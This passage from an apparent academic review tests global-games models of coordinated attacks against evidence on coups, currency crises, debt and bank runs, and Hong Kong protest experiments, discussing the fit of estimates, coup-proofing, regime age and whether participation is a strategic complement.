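The estimated standard deviation of signal errors is 1.02. With the standard deviation of strength fixed at 1, the usual condition guarantees a single threshold if the standard deviation of the errors is at most √(2π), or about 2.51. Baker and colleagues report a typical value of about 1.75 once they include country characteristics, and the coefficients of their preferred version imply lower values, roughly 0.6 in 1950 and 1.4 in 2021. All of these values satisfy the condition.

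This shows that the estimates are consistent with the method. Because the method assumes a single threshold, this consistency is not independent evidence that real coups have one. The estimated noise also depends on the assumed sizes, and tends to be larger if conspiracies are assumed to involve at most 5 per cent of people and popular coups at least 95 per cent.

Reproducing the recorded mix of coups is a harder test of the fitted game. We calculated the last column below from the estimates that exclude country characteristics.

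| Assumed size | Outcome | Recorded coups | Coups expected from the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Failed | 198 | About 225 |
| Weak | Succeeded | 0 | About 70 |
| Intermediate | Failed | 254 | About 120 |
| Intermediate | Succeeded | 305 | About 300 |
| Strong | Failed | 11 | Fewer than 1 |
| Strong | Succeeded | 71 | About 125 |

The estimates fit recorded coups poorly. They imply that 59 per cent of coups should succeed, when only 45 per cent did, and that about 70 should succeed with hardly any participants, when none did. This is because the estimated average strength is only 0.07, so nearly half of all regimes have a strength below zero and would fall to an attempt that nobody joined. That makes it hard to interpret strength as the share of people needed to overthrow the regime.

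Some of the mismatch may come from how historians describe coups. A small plot that succeeds may attract supporters within hours and no longer look like a conspiracy. The 11 popular coups that failed also fit the model poorly. A coup that at least 90 per cent of people join can fail only if the collapse threshold is above 0.9, and the estimates almost never produce a threshold that high. Adding country characteristics may improve the fit, but the version without them shows how much the results depend on the assumed sizes.

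### What makes coups more common or more successful?

Complete data on country characteristics are available for 5,076 country-years, including 398 coups. All characteristics come from the previous year. The table gives the direction of the main estimates in the model with noisy signals.

| Characteristic | Benefit of a coup | Strength of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income and faster growth | Lower | No clear effect |
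| More democracy | Lower | No clear effect |
| Older regime | Lower | No clear effect |
| Faster population growth | No clear effect | Higher |
| More coup-proofing | No clear effect | Lower |

Baker and colleagues use the democracy estimate to calculate how many coups there would have been if every country had been one standard deviation more democratic on a standard index. The number falls from 398 to about 370, or 7 per cent. Failed coups fall by 8 per cent and successful ones by 6 per cent. The calculation changes only the benefit of a coup, so it omits any effect democracy might have through growth or the quality of information.

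Coup-proofing is any arrangement intended to protect a government from its own army, such as dividing the armed forces. A one-standard-deviation increase in coup-proofing is associated with about 200 successful coups instead of 173, and about 198 failed ones instead of 225. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because governments in danger are more likely to adopt such measures, not because the measures help coups succeed. Using the previous year's coup-proofing doesn't solve this problem, since a government can be in danger for many years, so the estimate doesn't show whether coup-proofing works.

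The total number of coups stays at 398 in this exercise because, in the model, strength doesn't affect whether an attempt takes place. In the basic game, by contrast, a regime's strength does much to discourage people from attacking. If plotters call off a coup because the presidential guard is too strong, this appears in Baker and colleagues' model as a low benefit. In effect, "benefit" in their model means whatever predicts attempts, and "strength" means whatever predicts success.

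Separating strength from the benefit requires at least one characteristic that affects only strength, and Baker and colleagues assume that coup-proofing is one. When they allow it to affect the benefit too, its estimated effect on the benefit is close to zero, and the other estimates barely change. However, a deterrent effect could still be hidden if governments adopt coup-proofing just when more people want to overthrow them.

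The estimates for changes over time are less stable. Coup attempts have become rarer in recent decades, while their success rate has stayed about the same. The estimated benefit of a coup falls over time both with almost exact signals and with noisy ones, so this finding is firmer than the others. Regimes also become stronger in the version with almost exact signals, but in the version with noisy signals their strength shows no clear trend and the signals become noisier instead.

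### Why do older regimes face fewer coups?

Regimes were on average 5.7 years old when a coup succeeded, 11.5 when one failed, and 16.9 in years without a coup. This fits a hazard that falls with age, which several of the models can explain.

If survivors are stronger than average, as in the fixed-strength game, older regimes should have higher estimated strength. Baker and colleagues find instead that age lowers the benefit of a coup. They estimate that, for a regime at average risk, being twenty years older reduces the yearly chance of a coup attempt from about 7.8 to 6.2 per cent.

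This is weaker evidence against learning than it seems. Officers who have learned that a regime is strong, as in Little's model, will attempt fewer coups against it. In Baker and colleagues' model, fewer attempts can appear only as a lower benefit, so an age effect on the benefit could reflect contentment, fear or learning from experience.

The strength estimates show no clear effect of age, but they also do not rule out a sizeable one. They rely on the 398 coups, whereas the benefit estimates use all 5,076 country-years. In the version with almost exact signals, the 95 per cent range for the effect of twenty years of age runs from a fall in strength of 0.10 to a rise of 0.21, which would reduce the success rate of coups by about 8 percentage points. In the version with noisy signals, the maximum rise is only about 0.05. Plotters may also be selective about which regimes they attack. If they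 move against an old regime only when it is unusually weak, the old regimes that face coups will look no stronger than young ones.

The effect of a regime's age may also reflect lasting differences between countries. A successful coup usually resets the regime's age to zero, so countries with frequent coups tend to have young regimes. Comparing each country only with itself would best address this problem, but coups are too rare for Baker and colleagues to do so fully. They do adjust for differences between regions, which hardly changes the effect of age.

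Their data include 463 failed coups, so they could support a more direct test of learning that compares attempts in the same country before and after a failure. The current model can't make this comparison because it treats every country-year as a separate game. It also combines a country's coups in a given year into one record, so a second attempt a few weeks after a failed one would not be counted separately.

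### Disagreement among currency forecasters

Currency markets, unlike coup records, provide a regular measure of what informed people believe. Prati and Sbracia (2010), in *Uncertainty and Currency Crises*, use monthly surveys of forecasters in six Asian economies between 1995 and 2005. They use the typical forecast of economic growth to measure expected fundamentals and the spread of forecasts to measure uncertainty. Their proxy for attack size is an index of pressure on the currency, which rises when the currency loses value, reserves fall or real interest rates are high.

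The theory predicts that uncertainty raises the collapse threshold in good times and lowers it in bad times. In the earlier example with p = 0.5 and private signals of precision 1, reducing the precision of the shared belief from 1 to 0.25 raises the threshold from 0.22 to 0.44 when the shared mean is 1, because people trust the good news less. When the shared mean is 0, the same reduction lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.56, because people trust the bad news less.

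Prati and Sbracia find this pattern. These are the average values of their pressure index:

| Expected growth | Forecasters mostly agree | Forecasters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| Good | −0.16 | 0.80 |

A crisis could itself make forecasters disagree, so Prati and Sbracia isolate the changes in Asian forecasts that follow from forecasts of American consumption and unemployment, which Asian currency crises hardly affect. The pattern remains, and it also holds in the months up to July 1997, before most of the pegs broke.

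However, the result isn't evidence for global games over older theories. Prati and Sbracia prove that a model in Krugman's tradition, with no coordination problem and no private signals, makes the same prediction. People in that model also respond less to news they trust less.

The spread of forecasts is also a poor measure of private precision. If each forecaster honestly reports her best estimate, the variance of the forecasts is

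β/(α + β)²

When the precision of the shared belief, α, is 1, the spread of forecasts is 0.16 whether the precision of private signals, β, is 0.25 or 4. Forecasters with poor private signals agree because they rely on the shared belief, while those with good signals agree because they see nearly the same thing. The number of equilibria depends on which case holds, and we can't infer that from the spread alone. Prati and Sbracia's estimates suggest that private information was more precise than public information in four of the six economies, but not in Hong Kong or Singapore.

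Metz (2003), in *The Role of Information Disparity in the Mexican Peso Crisis 1994/95*, tries to separate the two kinds of information, because in theory their precision mostly has opposite effects on the risk of a crisis. Mexico published regular figures on the real economy but very few on its reserves and money supply. Metz finds that secrecy about reserves and money was harmful because the market was optimistic about them, so clear public figures might have supported the peso. Growing certainty and growing pessimism about the real economy together seem to have contributed to the crisis, so greater openness would not always have helped. But Metz infers which kind of information mattered from the direction of the effects, which assumes the model is right.

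Tillmann (2004), in *Disparate information and the probability of currency crises*, uses fund prices instead of forecasts. The measure is the gap between the price of a fund that invests in one country and the value of the assets it owns, which may widen when foreign and domestic investors have different information. Smaller gaps went with a lower probability of crisis. Metz describes an earlier version that found this for the French franc and the Italian lira in 1992. Tillmann's result need not conflict with Prati and Sbracia's if expected fundamentals were fairly good, but it does not show the reversal that they find in bad times.

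These studies all leave repeated attacks largely unexplored. Prati and Sbracia treat each month as a new one-shot game in which speculators ignore the past. They get similar results when they add the previous month's pressure to the calculation, but this doesn't show what speculators learned from a peg's survival.

### Runs on lenders

Financial runs leave more detailed records than coups. Schroth, Suarez and Taylor (2014), in *Dynamic debt runs and financial fragility*, study conduits, investment vehicles that banks set up to hold long-term assets and fund them with short-term debt called commercial paper. Between August and December 2007, this debt fell by $370 billion in the United States, or about a third. By the end of the year, roughly 40 per cent of conduits had stopped replacing debt as it came due.

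In the model, everyone sees the value of a conduit's assets. Each creditor's loan matures at a different time, so a creditor deciding whether to renew has to consider whether others will refuse before her new loan comes due. Creditors run once debt is too high relative to assets. This threshold arises because people have to live with a choice for some time while conditions change, as in Frankel and Pauzner's model of workers changing sectors, rather than from private signals.

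Schroth and colleagues find that small changes near the threshold have large effects. Late in a simulated crisis, the chance of a run within three months is 70 per cent. If creditors could recover 92.9 per cent of the assets' value in a forced sale instead of 92.0 per cent, the chance would fall to 39 per cent. Reducing debt by about 1 per cent of assets has almost the same effect. A conduit would have to make the loans almost three times as long to get the same improvement.

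The model accounts for 73 per cent of the fall in outstanding debt. It also matches the sharp rise in the interest rates that conduits paid before a run, at least for conduits with weak guarantees from their banks. It predicts too many runs on conduits with strong guarantees. Schroth and colleagues say they assume that creditors fear one another's withdrawals and do not test this against other explanations. Some conduits also recovered after a run, so a run was often an attack that the regime survived.

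*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) comes closer to testing for coordination. It uses confidential records of payments between American banks in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. Among 663 banks that made enough payments to study, 22 had outflows more than five standard deviations above normal on at least one day. A list of failed banks would omit most of these runs, just as a list of fallen governments omits failed coups.

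Weak banks were more likely to suffer a run, but many banks in worse condition than those hit did not. By our calculation, about 7 per cent of the banks with publicly traded shares in the sample suffered a run, compared with 1 per cent of the others. Cipriani and colleagues see this difference as evidence that public signals help depositors coordinate. Withdrawals from the affected banks on Friday 10 March were also concentrated after the authorities announced the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

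This fits the theory that shared news can make a run self-fulfilling. But share prices also give information about a bank's condition, and a fall in price was not enough to start a run. Only nine of the 30 banks whose shares lost more than 20 per cent suffered one. The attackers were also very different from the crowd in the basic game. A few very large depositors withdrew most of the money, and a depositor that large may affect the outcome alone.

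The runs ended as suddenly as they began. Almost all the unusual outflows came on two days, and Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the New York Fed, reports that they stopped on 14 March. In the fixed-strength game, such a pause would result from what depositors learned from the banks' survival. But the banks had also changed. They borrowed heavily to replace the lost money, often more than they had lost. In the abstract of a June 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues add that surviving banks eventually replaced uninsured deposits with insured ones, at higher interest rates. Insured depositors have much less reason to run, so the run itself may have made these banks harder to attack.

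### Does a bigger protest attract more people?

The models assume that people have more reason to attack when they expect others to. Schroth and colleagues cite some evidence for this in banking, a study by Iyer and Puri which found that depositors at an Indian bank were more likely to run when their peers did. But in an experiment in Hong Kong, people were less likely to protest when they expected others to.

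Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked university students whether they planned to attend an upcoming protest in the city's antiauthoritarian movement and how many others they expected to attend. The day before the protest, they gave a random subset of the students truthful information about other people's plans, then asked again about expected turnout. Random assignment let them separate the effect of the students' beliefs from other differences between students.

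Students were less likely to attend if they came to expect a larger protest and more likely if they came to expect a smaller one. The working paper *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* describes this as consistent evidence of strategic substitutes, meaning that each person has less reason to protest when others do.

If protest generally works this way, the basic game is the wrong model for it. Suppose the personal cost of attending is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a student goes if her cost is below 1 − A, where A is the share she expects to attend. If everyone expected 70 per cent to go, only 30 per cent would want to. The only turnout people could correctly expect is 50 per cent. Expecting a huge protest or none would not be self-fulfilling, so the model would not need private signals to determine which occurs.

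Protesters and speculators might differ because their payoffs do. In the basic game, only attackers gain when the regime falls. This is true of a speculator, who profits from a devaluation only if she has sold the currency, and it may be true of an officer who hopes for a post in the new government. But a citizen who stays at home shares the gain from a new government, so that gain can't persuade her to protest if her presence makes no difference to the outcome. She needs a personal reason to go, such as a sense of duty, and she may feel it less strongly when she expects the streets to be full.

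One experiment is not enough to show that complementarity is absent from every uprising. The students were deciding whether to join a single protest in a long movement, and it was unlikely to bring down the government that day. People might respond differently if the regime seemed close to collapse, or if a larger crowd made arrest much less likely. A large turnout could make the same person less willing to join an ordinary march but more willing to join a dangerous one. Testing this would require repeating the experiment when the danger was greater, which would be hard to do ethically.

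The result still matters for how we read Baker and colleagues' estimates. They assume, without testing it, that coup participants have more reason to join when others do. That assumption seems reasonable for officers who may face prison if too few colleagues join them. It is less certain for the popular coups in their data, the ones they treat as having almost everyone's participation.

In a later Hong Kong experiment, *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) randomly gave some students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. These students were also more likely to attend a protest a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed.

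This result is consistent with the prediction that a failed attack discourages the next one. The experiment compares students who received the incentive with students who didn't, and both groups could see that the government was still in power. Any discouragement from its survival would affect both groups and cancel out of the comparison. Taking part once made students more likely to take part again, an effect that the repeated games leave out. In those games, people return to attack a regime only because of what they believe about it and what they stand to gain or lose.
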